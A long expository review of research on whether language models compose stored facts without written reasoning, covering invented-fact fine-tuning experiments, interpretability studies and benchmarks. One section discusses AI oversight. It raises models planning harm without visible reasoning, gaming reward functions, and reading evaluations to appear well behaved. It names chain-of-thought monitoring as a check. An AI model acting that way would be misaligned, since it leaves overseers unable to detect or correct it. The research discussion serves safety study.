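The training data determine every score except $x$. Minimizing the Frobenius norm, $\sqrt{3+x^2}$, gives $x=0$, so Raul gets no language. The nuclear norm is 2.24 at $x=0$ but 2 at $x=1$, where the two rows are identical. With three new residents for each known one, the same calculation gives $x=0.58$. This agrees with the paper's theorem, which guarantees a margin of at least $\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}}$ when new residents ($m_{\text{test}}$) outnumber known ones ($m_{\text{train}}$). The theorem describes the smallest-norm solution, which training may not reach, as in Lin and colleagues' analysis.

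This mechanism doesn't directly solve the memorization puzzle. In Huang and colleagues' task, some facts are missing and the norm determines how the model fills the gaps, but a model that memorizes a complete list of edges has no such gaps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues make this point, but say a similar effect might play some role because the loss doesn't fix the exact scores.

The calculation works just as well if we replace French with an arbitrary attribute. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented names. They gave some names real pairings of cities and languages, and others arbitrary pairings, such as a country and a programming language. After training on a few people with both attributes, the models inferred the second attribute for people who had only the first. One false inference was that Raul codes in Java.

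The paper measures how many of ten candidates a model ranked above the answer that follows the pattern. For real pairs of cities and languages, the average was between 0 and 0.13. A model that had learned only the type of answer, such as a programming language, would average 2. In 10 of the 20 combinations of model and arbitrary pairing, the average was below 1, but the highest was 4.55. So the false inferences were common but varied widely across models and pairings, and prior knowledge probably makes the true ones easier to learn.

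### How far the argument extends

The path-finding results come from symbolic graphs with a very regular shape. In a harder version, every node outside the root branched into two, so the model had to choose at each step. Accuracy remained above chance, but it was much lower when whole branches from the root had no path examples in training than when only individual leaves lacked them.

Training on edges in both directions was also essential for the large path-star graphs. With only forward edges, such as "B1 B2", the models did poorly at writing the path in either direction. With only backward edges, they could write some paths from the leaf to the root but not from the root to the leaf. Language models have trouble recalling a fact in the reverse of the direction they learned it, a problem called the reversal curse. On small graphs, a geometry formed even when the models were trained on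 edges in just one direction, so the models trained on large graphs may have needed the reverse edges to retrieve the facts rather than to arrange them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave this question open.

They also grant that a lookup table is enough to explain how transformers store disjoint facts. The geometric picture seems necessary only when facts depend on each other, as the edges of a path do. Even then, the two pictures may be hard to distinguish in a deep network, which can use both structured embeddings and a table of associations.

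The path-star graph is especially well suited to geometric storage. Without the root, its paths are separate groups, so finding the first node on B3's path only requires finding the one in the same group as B3. Knowing which entities are close to each other is enough to do this.

Closeness alone can't identify the answer to a question with named relations. "Imagine" is two facts away from Yoko Ono, but also from John Lennon's birthplace, his mother and his profession. In Wang and colleagues' random graph, each entity starts 400 two-hop chains, so knowing which entities were two hops away would still leave several hundred candidates. The score $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$ is also the same in both directions, so by itself it can't distinguish a mother from her child.

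This may be why those models never composed two OOD facts, even though Zhang and colleagues found that a similar model placed entities with shared neighbours closer together. The models could have had some geometric structure without being able to use it to answer the questions.

Embeddings can store named relations if an MLP selects the right answer, as in the earlier construction by Ravfogel and colleagues. They found this structure in trained one-layer models, then tested it by freezing the MLP and giving the subjects new embeddings built for an entirely different set of facts. The MLP retrieved the new facts without further training, so it had learned a general way to select answers rather than a table of facts.

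That is good evidence that facts are stored in embeddings, but the geometry differs from the one in the path-star task. Each embedding contains a subject's direct answers, not its distance from every other node in the graph, so the model still has to chain facts to answer multi-hop questions.

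## Large models fine-tuned on invented facts

Unlike the small transformers trained on symbols, a large language model already knows a great deal when it learns a new fact. To test whether it can compose new facts, researchers can fine-tune it on facts about invented people. The model can't have memorized the composed answers during pretraining, because no pretraining document can contain them.

### The two-hop curse and its revision

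Balesni, Korbak and Evans published experiments of this kind in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*. They made the general claim in the subtitle that language models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. They later added a notice that newer research contradicted key claims in the paper. In September 2025 they released a revised version, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

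The revised paper still reports, as its first finding, the failure that gave it its original title: models could not directly compose two invented facts from separate documents. But Balesni and colleagues no longer treat this as a general limit. They added an experiment in which a model composes an invented fact with a real one, and now conclude that language models are capable of latent two-hop reasoning, though not reliably. The newer research probably included work by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt from December 2024, since the added experiment builds on their design.

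### Two invented facts

The original experiment used 693 invented triplets, such as Russ, Hay and Showing, in which Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The names look odd because each had to be a single token for Llama 3.

The training data contained the two single facts for each of the 693 triplets. For 450 triplets, it also contained the composed question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", once with a chain of thought and once with a direct answer. The composed questions for the other 243 formed the test set. With 30 paraphrases of every question and answer, there were 68,580 training examples.

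Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these data. All four learned the individual facts. They did well on the test questions when they wrote a chain of thought, but their accuracy was at chance when they didn't.

A model could have a weak ability that accuracy doesn't measure, for example if it usually ranked the right city second. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers therefore also compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on the same answers in shuffled order. Even a slight preference for the right city would make the loss on the right answers lower, but the two losses were nearly identical throughout training. For Llama, direct accuracy also stayed at chance when the researchers removed the chain-of-thought examples or all the composed examples.

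Given the experiments on small transformers, we would expect this failure. In the test questions, both facts are OOD, and the bridge entity never served as a bridge in training. Composed examples are also scarce. Each of the 450 triplets supplies two facts and one composed question, so φ is 0.5 if we count only direct answers and ignore paraphrases, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main run. Llama and Qwen made a single pass through the data, about 4,300 steps, with no weight decay. Under these conditions, memorizing 450 composed answers would be easy, and little in the training pushed the models to learn to compose facts instead.

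Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may have been too low, and add that nobody knows whether it is high enough in ordinary pretraining text.

### Two repairs that failed

The researchers then tried to remove two possible obstacles in Llama 3 8B. One was the order of the layers storing the facts, so they stored the marriages in layers 0–12 and the birthplaces in layers 12–24, then trained all layers on the composed examples. They ran these stages twice to limit forgetting. As a control, they ran the same stages with all layers trainable.

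Direct answers stayed close to chance, so layer order can't be the only obstacle. The two lookups may also be mismatched. Layers 12–24 learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contained the name "Hay", and that stage didn't train them to respond to the vector the model forms at "Russ's spouse". Training in stages also made the models worse at recalling the single facts, which caused some of the failures.

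The other repair rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues took the vector $h$ after block 10 of 32, at the last token of the words that describe the bridge entity. In a question about the singer of the song "Imagine", this would be the end of the song's title. They added a term to the usual loss,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

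and tried two versions of it. In one, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ was low if the logit lens could read the bridge entity from $h$, so it rewarded a match with the output code. In the other, it was low if $h$ pointed in the same direction as the bridge entity's embedding, the raw input code.

Neither version helped with direct answers. The extra loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions. The model had evidently memorized the vector for each training question without learning a general way to find a person's spouse at that position.

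This kind of supervision does not fix the problem, but the result leaves open whether a model that represented the bridge entity would still fail, because Llama never represented it on the test questions. Balesni and colleagues also note that their loss rewards only the first lookup. A loss that also required the bridge entity's vector to influence the answer would need second-order gradients, which are difficult to compute in large training runs.

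A model can answer "Who is Russ married to?" and yet not represent Hay at "Russ's spouse", possibly because it retrieves the fact at a different point in the text. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes a method that copies selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the pretrained one, to see which of them a new fact depends on. It finds that the model may add information about the relation while it processes the entity's name, or may recall the fact at the final token, just before it answers. Sometimes either route is enough, and sometimes the model needs both. If the model can recall a fact only at the final token of a question, that fact would not be available in the middle of a longer question. Johnston and colleagues' small models may have had the same problem with the question mark in their data.

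### Both facts in one document or one prompt

Llama 3 8B did answer directly with above-chance accuracy in two easier conditions. In one, Balesni and colleagues kept the facts and test questions the same but always stated a person's marriage and the spouse's birthplace in the same training document, with the marriage first because of the reversal curse.

The researchers themselves suggest a simple alternative explanation for this success. When the model learns to predict "Showing" in such a document, "Russ" appears earlier in the text. Training can then link Russ directly to Showing, so the model doesn't need Hay to answer the question. When the facts are in separate documents, Russ helps to predict only Hay.

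Text between the two facts could weaken the effect, depending on what it was about. A few sentences on the couple's heights and their love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered the accuracy, and facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the loss was still better than chance. Related facts in real pretraining text often have other material between them, so a model can probably learn some of these links from ordinary documents, but not all.

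In the other condition, the researchers skipped fine-tuning and put the two facts in the prompt, mixed in random order with the facts of ten other triplets. They asked for a direct answer. The model has to combine the facts when it answers, because it has never seen these people before. But it doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights, and attention can reach both facts in any layer, so the result shows latent reasoning but not the chaining of stored facts.

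### One invented fact and one natural fact

The experiment added in the revision avoids both of these limitations. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets that connect fictional people to real things. One dataset assigns people favourite programming languages, and Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each dataset separately, then asked for properties of the real things, such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language. To answer correctly, the model has to know from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala.

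Over 63 types of question, the averages were:

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Invented fact alone (Nadia's favourite language) | over 99% |
| Natural fact alone (the creator of Scala) | about 65% |
| Both together, answered directly | about 20% |

The 20% figure understates the model's ability to combine facts it knew, because it often didn't know the natural fact. If all its composed answers came from cases in which it knew both facts, it succeeded in a little under a third of those cases. The results also varied widely by type of bridge entity and type of answer, so the average combines clear successes with near-complete failures.

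This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a model can compose stored facts. Nadia doesn't exist, so no pretraining document can connect her to Odersky, and the fine-tuning data mention Scala but not Odersky. This rules out the kind of direct link that could explain the success with shared documents. The training data also contain no composed questions, so the model can't have memorized the answers. Both facts have to come from the weights, unlike in the test with facts in the prompt.

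The researchers again compared losses, and the loss on the right answers was well below the loss on shuffled ones. This makes lucky guessing a poor explanation too, because a model that tended to name a famous programmer whenever a question asked for the creator of a language would favour both sets of answers equally.

Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts can't produce above-chance performance here. This is true of shortcuts that come from seeing the person and the answer together, but it is less clear for the kind of direct link that Lin and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues, found in small models. Learning that Nadia's favourite language is Scala might make the model's vector for Nadia more like its vector for Scala, and some of the information it stores about Scala could then carry over to Nadia. The model would still be combining two separately learned facts, but it might do so without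 looking up Scala first. Accuracy and loss can't distinguish this route from one that does look up Scala.

### What pretraining contributes

Fine-tuning on one of these datasets took only about 100 steps, with around 20 facts, 20 passes and four examples per step. Small transformers needed hundreds of thousands of steps to learn composition from scratch, so Llama must have had most of the necessary machinery before fine-tuning.

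Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, propose an explanation of how this works. In their standard example, a model learns from fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo. When asked what language the people in John Doe's city speak, it answers "Japanese".

They propose that MLP layers and attention heads work together in an "extractive structure". Fine-tuning stores the new fact by changing the weights of some components, called the informative components. Upstream components query these, and downstream components process the result. In the example, a query about John Doe's city would retrieve Tokyo, and the downstream components would map Tokyo to Japanese. Fine-tuning only has to add the fact about John Doe, because the upstream and downstream components already work.

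Feng and colleagues argue that models build these structures in pretraining, when they come across implications of facts they have already learned. Suppose a model has stored which cities many people live in and then reads about the languages those people hear around them. It can predict this text better if it learns to get from the person to the city and from the city to the language. If the implications came first, the model could only memorize them. The account predicts that facts must come before their implications in training, and the group's experiments support this.

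Feng and colleagues also found that models can learn a fact in early or late layers, and that where they learn it affects how they generalize. The order of the layers may explain this, since John Doe's city has to be available early enough for later layers to find the language spoken there. A new fact about Tokyo, such as the name of an invented mayor, would have to be stored late enough for the model to use it after identifying someone's city. If fine-tuning can put facts in late layers in a usable form, large pretrained models have an advantage over the small ordinary transformers, in which isolated facts did not work as the second hop. When the other fact was natural, Balesni and colleagues tested invented facts only as the first hop.

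Some facts a model learned in pretraining support new inferences better than others, which may partly explain the large differences between question types. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model generalize from what it learns in fine-tuning, from "inert" facts, which it can recall but not use in this way. Facts were more likely to be active if a linear function could read them from the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning. Whether a fact could be read this way predicted generalization better than whether the model could recall it, and still helped predict generalization after controls for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject occurred. But the paper studies inferences from statistical regularities, which do not always hold, so its results may not carry over to questions with one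 definite answer.

### The bridge entity as output and as input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model fails to combine two invented facts because its output code for a name doesn't match its input code. The same mismatch prevents chaining in a simple associative memory. The model learns "Hay" as an output from the fact about the marriage and as an input from the fact about the birthplace, and nothing in either fact makes the two codes match.

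The hypothesis fits most of the results. When the model writes the name down in a chain of thought, its output becomes an input, and when the facts are in one document, the model can link Russ directly to Showing. The hypothesis also explains why putting the facts in the right layers didn't help.

But it doesn't explain the result with Nadia. Fine-tuning also taught Llama to produce "Scala" as an output, so the same mismatch should have blocked the second lookup. Balesni and colleagues consider whether models represent facts from pretraining differently from facts learned in fine-tuning, but find this insufficient because it leaves unexplained why the two kinds would combine with each other. They also cite evidence that the reversal curse affects both kinds, so the two are similar in at least one respect. In their preliminary experiments, the learning rate, the number of passes and the use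 of paraphrases did not account for the difference.

A 2026 preprint by Shi, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tests the hypothesis more directly. It repeats the experiment with invented people and real things in a slightly larger version, with 18 sets of 20 facts and 1,380 composed questions. Shi then adds a different loss in fine-tuning. The target is the vector that the original model forms in a middle or late layer $t$ when it reads the name of the real thing $o$ in a neutral sentence, "This is about $o$". If $e_t(o)$ is this vector and $h_t$ is the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the favourite programming language of Nadia", the loss is

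$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h_t-e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}.$$

A further term keeps the vectors for other people where they were. For the two earlier losses, the table gives the better result from the original strength $c$ and Shi's own setting:

| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts only | 11% | 17% |
| With the loss based on the raw embedding | 11% | 17% |
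| With the loss based on the logit lens | 20% | 22% |
| With Shi's loss | 41% | 49% |
| Natural fact alone, real thing named | 66% | 67% |

Shi describes the 17% as a reproduction of the two-hop curse, while Balesni and colleagues regard their similar figure of 20% as proof that models can compose facts. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the model composes some facts but far fewer than it could if it always passed on the right vector.

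The large improvement from changing the vector is good evidence for a mismatch. It also suggests a more precise hypothesis, that the second lookup needs the form the bridge entity takes in the middle layers after the model has read its name, rather than the output code or the raw embedding. If so, Balesni and colleagues' two losses used the wrong targets.

Shi checked this in a related setting, where fine-tuning changes a fact the model already has. For instance, the model learns that a real person is now a citizen of Japan, and then has to name the head of state of that person's country. Plain fine-tuning gave 30% correct answers on 213 such questions. With the new loss, the three models tested got 62–71%. With the output or input embedding as the target and everything else unchanged, accuracy was 22–27%.

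Activation patching supports the same conclusion. In models fine-tuned without the new loss, Shi replaced the vector for the person's country with the vector that the original model forms on reading "Japan". This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%. Substituting the vector for the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. So the second lookup still works after fine-tuning, and it gives the right answer much more often when it receives the right input.

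These results come from a single preprint and need replication. The loss also supplies the missing match separately for every new fact, so it doesn't teach a model a general method of composing. Most importantly, the model already knew every bridge entity in Shi's experiments. The experiments did not test Russ and Hay, and the difference between their case and Nadia's remains unexplained.

One plausible explanation is that Scala has appeared in many contexts, while the model met Hay in only two facts. Pretraining text uses Scala as the answer to some questions and the subject of others, and sometimes connects facts through it. Such text could give the model a vector for Scala that works reasonably well in both roles, and a copy of Scala's properties in layers where a second lookup can reach them. The explanation would fit the small-model experiments, in which an isolated fact could work as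 the first hop if other training examples had prepared the bridge entity and the second lookup. Researchers could test it by giving invented bridge entities many more facts and roles, and checking whether composition appears before any test question has an example in training.

### What the results mean for oversight

Balesni and colleagues wanted to know, for AI safety reasons, whether models have to write out complex reasoning. If they do, a person or another model can read it and notice plans to cause harm. If models couldn't combine even two facts internally, that would suggest that harmful plans, which take many more steps, also need written reasoning. The original finding seemed to offer this reassurance.

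The revision warns against that conclusion, because the failure with two invented facts may come from the artificial way they were taught, and the same models succeeded under other conditions. Successes on real questions can make a model look better at combining facts than it is, because it may have seen the relevant facts together in pretraining.

Two-hop trivia also differs from the reasoning that matters most for safety, such as finding a flaw in a reward function or figuring out how an evaluation works in order to appear well behaved. The facts needed for these tasks may be in the model's prompt, and Llama 3 8B could combine some facts from its prompt without writing out any steps. They may also be much more prominent in the model's weights than the birthplace of a stranger's spouse. An average of 20% on questions about Nadia and others like her is therefore weak evidence about what an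 agent could plan without writing out its steps.

The researchers recommend testing oversight directly: an agent attempts realistic tasks, including harmful ones, while another model monitors its chain of thought, to see whether the monitor catches misbehaviour. This avoids extrapolating from trivia, but it measures only the models and tasks tested. Experiments on how models combine facts are still needed to predict when a different model might manage without written steps.

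## What happens inside a pretrained model during a two-hop question

Accuracy on questions about Nadia's favourite language can't show whether a model first looks up Scala or links Nadia directly to the answer. To distinguish the two, researchers look for the bridge entity, Scala, in activations across the layers of a pretrained model, then change those activations to see whether the answer changes.

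### The bridge entity at the end of the song title

In early 2024, Yang and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind, testing LLaMA-2 on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is named". The study is now mainly of historical interest because LLaMA-2 is a model family from 2023. They used the logit lens to compare prompts about different songs, and they also kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Changing the relation is a harder test, since the title alone might trigger recall of the singer.

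At the best layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the bridge entity was more probable when the prompt contained the right song in 71% of cases, and when it contained the right relation in 63%, compared with 50% by chance. The 70-billion-parameter model showed more evidence of the first hop, with figures of 78% and 76%.

The 71%, however, comes from the last layer, where the vector can no longer affect the answer because no later layer can carry it to the end of the prompt. The lens there shows only which word the model would write next, and a singer's name could easily follow a song title. The 63% is more informative because it comes from layer 20 of 32.

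### Does recalling the bridge entity affect the answer?

To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues compared the model's prediction after the two-hop prompt, $p_2$, with its prediction after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is named", $p_1$. They measured the similarity of the two with a consistency score,

$$\text{consistency}=-\tfrac12 H(p_2,p_1)-\tfrac12 H(p_1,p_2),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when both predictions favour the same words. They then changed the vector $x_l$ at the end of the song title by a tiny amount:

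$$\hat x_l = x_l+\alpha\,\nabla_{x_l}\log p_l(\text{Stevie}).$$

This direction increases the lens probability of the singer's name fastest. If the model uses the bridge entity to find the answer, a change in this direction should make the two predictions more consistent.

Consistency rose in 64% of cases at the best layer of the smallest model, 65% at 13 billion parameters and 61% at 70 billion. Chance is again 50%, which the researchers confirmed with an untrained model. The test is causal, but it measures only whether consistency rises, not by how much. In the smallest model, the best result came from layer 30, which leaves a single layer to carry the name to the end of the prompt and look up the mother. That is hardly enough for a second hop, although some middle layers also did better than chance.

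Both tests succeeded in 46% of cases when the song changed, compared with 25% by chance. If the two steps were unrelated, success rates of 71% and 64% would make both succeed about 45% of the time, so the joint figure adds little to the separate ones.

The averages combine question types with very different results. When a prompt asked for the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the second test succeeded in 82–89% of cases at every model size. But the number of question types with success rates above 80% fell from 10 in the smallest model to 5 in the largest. Yang and colleagues concluded that scale helps the first hop but not the second. It is doubtful that this holds for newer models, because the compositionality gap fell with size in Llama 3.

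### From the song title to the last word

A few months later, Biran and colleagues traced when each stage happens with Patchscopes, a method that reads an activation by having the model describe it. They took a vector from the two-hop prompt and inserted it at the placeholder that ends a second prompt, after short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model then continues by describing whatever the vector represents.

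The vector passes through more layers before the model produces the description, and those layers may do part of the retrieval. A successful reading therefore shows that the model can get from the vector to John Lennon, but it may not yet have done so at the layer the vector came from.

Biran and colleagues drew their questions from a set of 82,020 and compared those the model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts. The results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, were:

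| Stage | Right answers: average first layer | Share detected | Wrong answers: average first layer | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 46% | 11.9 | 46% |
| Information reaches the last word | 10.2 | 78% | 7.5 | 83% |
| Right answer readable at the last word | 13.5 | 74% | 17.2 | 40% |

The middle row counts a case if any of three tests succeeded. One test blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last word in seven neighbouring layers and checked whether the output changed. The other two checked for the bridge entity at the last word.

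When the model answered correctly, the stages came in the expected order. When it failed, information left "Imagine" an average of about four layers before the bridge entity became readable there. The model may therefore have passed information on before it had finished the first hop. The averages cover different sets of questions, though, and the pattern isn't universal. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in failures than successes.

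### What back-patching repairs

A model that identifies the bridge entity too late might still answer correctly if it could use its earlier layers again. Back-patching tests this by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, for example from layer 20 into layer 10, at the same position in a second run. Biran and colleagues did this separately at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and at the last word ("is"), and counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. Depending on the model, this repaired 32–66% of failures at "Imagine" and 36–62% at the last word. The often quoted 66% comes from Pythia 6.9B. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 39% and 47%.

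Back-patching doesn't add facts or change the weights, so the answers it corrects are good evidence that the model often has what it needs to answer but doesn't combine it in a single pass. They are weaker evidence about exactly what went wrong.

One reason is that each question allows many attempts. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and one success among them is enough. Some patches might work just by disturbing a wrong answer that scored slightly higher than the correct one. Inserting the same number of vectors from unrelated questions would show how often this happens. Counting a single success as enough also makes another result look better than it is. Back-patching "kept" 100% of the correct answers only in the sense that, for each question, at least one pair of layers left the answer intact.

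The patched vector also contains more than the bridge entity. In 40% of Llama 3 8B's failures, Patchscopes could already decode the right answer at the last word. A second pass through the middle layers might strengthen this answer without looking up John Lennon's spouse again. Patches at "Imagine" in LLaMA 2 13B worked best when the vector came from a fairly low layer. This suggests that the first hop sometimes needed more processing, and that patching did more than return a finished bridge entity to the layer with the second fact.

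Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a method of analysis rather than a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work. They expect chain of thought to be far more effective if accuracy is all that matters.

### Swapping Texas for California

A more specific test is to replace the bridge entity and see whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Their prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

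Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The Anthropic researchers therefore trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features influence each other and the output. The researchers remove the weaker connections and group related features by hand.

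In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the model more likely to name any capital. The Texas features and this group together promote Austin. Alongside this two-step route, the graph has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, not Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the same features in Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features stayed about the same, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

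To swap Texas for California, the researchers first found the California features using a second prompt about the state containing Oakland. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

This is much stronger evidence than a readable trace, because a link from Dallas to Austin can't produce Sacramento. The output must therefore depend on the representation of the state. The result doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to suppress one state and activate the other. Some swaps to places that aren't US states needed a stronger activation, possibly because the features for those places fit less naturally into this circuit.

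The Dallas question may also be easier than many others. Even a memory that just adds up scores can answer questions about capitals, because only Austin is both a capital and connected with Texas. The graph looks much like such a memory. Questions about spouses and mothers would need a more specific combination of the person and the relation, and the Dallas graph doesn't show whether Claude combines them in the same way.

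Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successful ones. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't show what determines which information moves to the last word.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the swap to a larger set of questions, using vision-language models, which take images as well as text. One question showed the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. When the researchers changed the components that represent the country, the answer changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Across 40 questions of six types, changing the country alone could redirect the answer, but changing the capital as well gave better control. This suggests that a change to the first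 entity doesn't always carry through the whole chain. Forty questions about flags are a narrow sample, but they make it less likely that the Dallas result is an isolated case.

### When the answer appears first

In a strict two-step process, the bridge entity should be present before the answer. Liu and colleagues challenged this account in January 2026 with a study of layer-order inversion, in which the answer becomes readable before the bridge entity. They used Patchscopes on questions of two to four hops that Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, answered correctly.

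The averages for two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B fit the strict order, with the bridge entity readable at the subject around layer 5 and the answer at the last word around layer 10. Individual questions vary a lot more. Among those for which Patchscopes could read both the first bridge entity and the answer, the answer came first in these shares of cases:

| Hops | Questions with both readable | Answer readable first |
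|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

So even with two hops, the usual order fails in more than a third of the cases where it can be checked.

These figures probably overstate the problem for the two-step account. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes produces noisy text from early layers, which may include a common country or city by chance. When they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the answer's average lead in four-hop questions fell from 1.4 layers to 0.2. When they filtered each question separately, it fell to 0.8. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average, even with four hops.

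Liu and colleagues propose a "recall-and-extract" account instead of strict hop-by-hop processing. Early MLP layers recall many entities related to the question, including possible final answers, and attention in deeper layers then extracts the one that fits. Recall happens at several words in parallel. By the time the model reaches the last word of a question about the spouse of a song's performer, the wording alone might make Yoko Ono somewhat more likely, before the model has clearly identified John Lennon. The researchers compare this early signal to intuition.

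Researchers tested whether the signal matters by adding noise to the subject's embedding, recording the resulting activations, and inserting them one at a time into a normal run. If the probability of the right answer fell, the original activation had contributed to that answer. In GPT-J, early activations at the last few words had a larger effect than those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, early activations at the last few words had a much smaller effect than those at the subject.

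The argument has a gap because the answer comes before the first bridge entity most clearly in Llama 3, where the early signal at the last words has little effect. The signal has more effect in GPT-J, but there the averages don't show the answer coming first. The intervention also replaces a whole vector, so even in GPT-J it can't show that the useful part was an early version of the answer. The useful part could have been information about the subject that a later layer needed.

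### Several routes to one answer

These findings are compatible if a model uses more than one route at once. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a direct link from Dallas to Austin and a route through Texas can both raise the score of Austin, and neither has to be sufficient alone. Liu and colleagues write the probability of an answer as a sum over possible routes:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\sum_{\pi}P(\pi\mid\text{question})\,P(\text{answer}\mid\pi,\text{question}).$$

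Here $\pi$ can be the route through the bridge entity, a direct link, or something else. This description is plausible, but it rules out very little. It would fit back-patching whether it failed or succeeded, since a successful patch could be giving the model another chance to recall the answer. A useful theory would also have to predict which route a model takes.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found one such predictor. For each of 12 tasks, they tested whether adding the same vector to the subject's input embedding brought it close to the output vector of the final answer. In tasks where this worked well, Llama 3 3B showed less trace of the intermediate result. How well it worked explained about 65% of the variation in that trace between tasks ($r^2=0.65$), and the average for the other models they tested was similar. In 82% of individual cases, the trace was either very weak or strong.

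The trace was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2=0.22$). A model can answer well without a readable bridge entity, or answer wrongly with one. A simple arrangement of the embeddings may let a model go directly from a film to a year, whereas other questions need the intermediate step. This is a correlation over 12 tasks, so another difference between the tasks could explain it, such as how often the subject and the final answer appear together in text.

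Other experiments also count against a single fixed circuit. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact. Filtering out questions that models can answer by a shortcut can make models seem to rely on the two-step route more exclusively than they do. Biran and colleagues' filter would have discarded the Dallas question if the model completed "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin", even though Claude also used Texas to answer it.

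Failures probably have several causes too. The bridge entity may arrive too late, as back-patching suggests, or in a form that the second lookup can't use, as in Shi's experiments. According to Pan and colleagues' survey, Yu and colleagues found in 2025 that models also often fail when later layers put so much weight on the bridge entity that it outscores the final answer. This would explain why the small models in the Hamlet example answered "Denmark" instead of naming its capital. Yu and colleagues improved accuracy considerably by letting earlier layers use information from later ones at other positions, which lets the model retry a lookup, much as looping does.

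## How often current models answer multi-hop questions directly

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, appears to chain more facts without written steps than earlier models could. It answered a three-step question correctly in all 20 attempts, and was right 70% of the time on four-step questions and 62% on five-step questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30%, 0% and 4% on three, four and five steps. These results come from a handful of hand-written questions. The best available scores on a dataset built to prevent shortcuts are from January 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly.

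### Keeping shortcuts out of the test

Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset from real facts. They left out questions with guessable answers and questions whose first and last entities may have appeared together in the training data. The dataset needs both filters because a model can guess a common answer it has never seen next to the subject, and an obscure answer, though hard to guess, may appear in the same encyclopedia article as the subject.

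The best scores are about 80% when the bridge entity is a country and 5% when it is a year, but they come from models from 2024 or earlier and are out of date. The gap between countries and years can't come from missing facts, because the score only counts questions whose single facts the model knows. One plausible reason is that ordinary text often uses a country as a step to another fact, such as its language or capital, but rarely uses a year this way. The small transformers could use a fact as the second hop only if training had prepared them for it, and pretraining may prepare models much better for facts about France than for facts about 1984. Alternatively, countries may just be easier to identify, because a model can infer them from many clues about a person or place.

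Companies don't publish the training text of their leading models, so the filter for shared documents has to search a public corpus instead.

### Questions built around numbers

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took a different approach in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (January 2026). He used integers to connect facts that people have little reason to write about together. An example is the question of which chemical element has an atomic number equal to Mozart's age at death. Mozart died at 35, and element 35 is bromine. Each fact appears in many documents, but hardly any would link Mozart to bromine.

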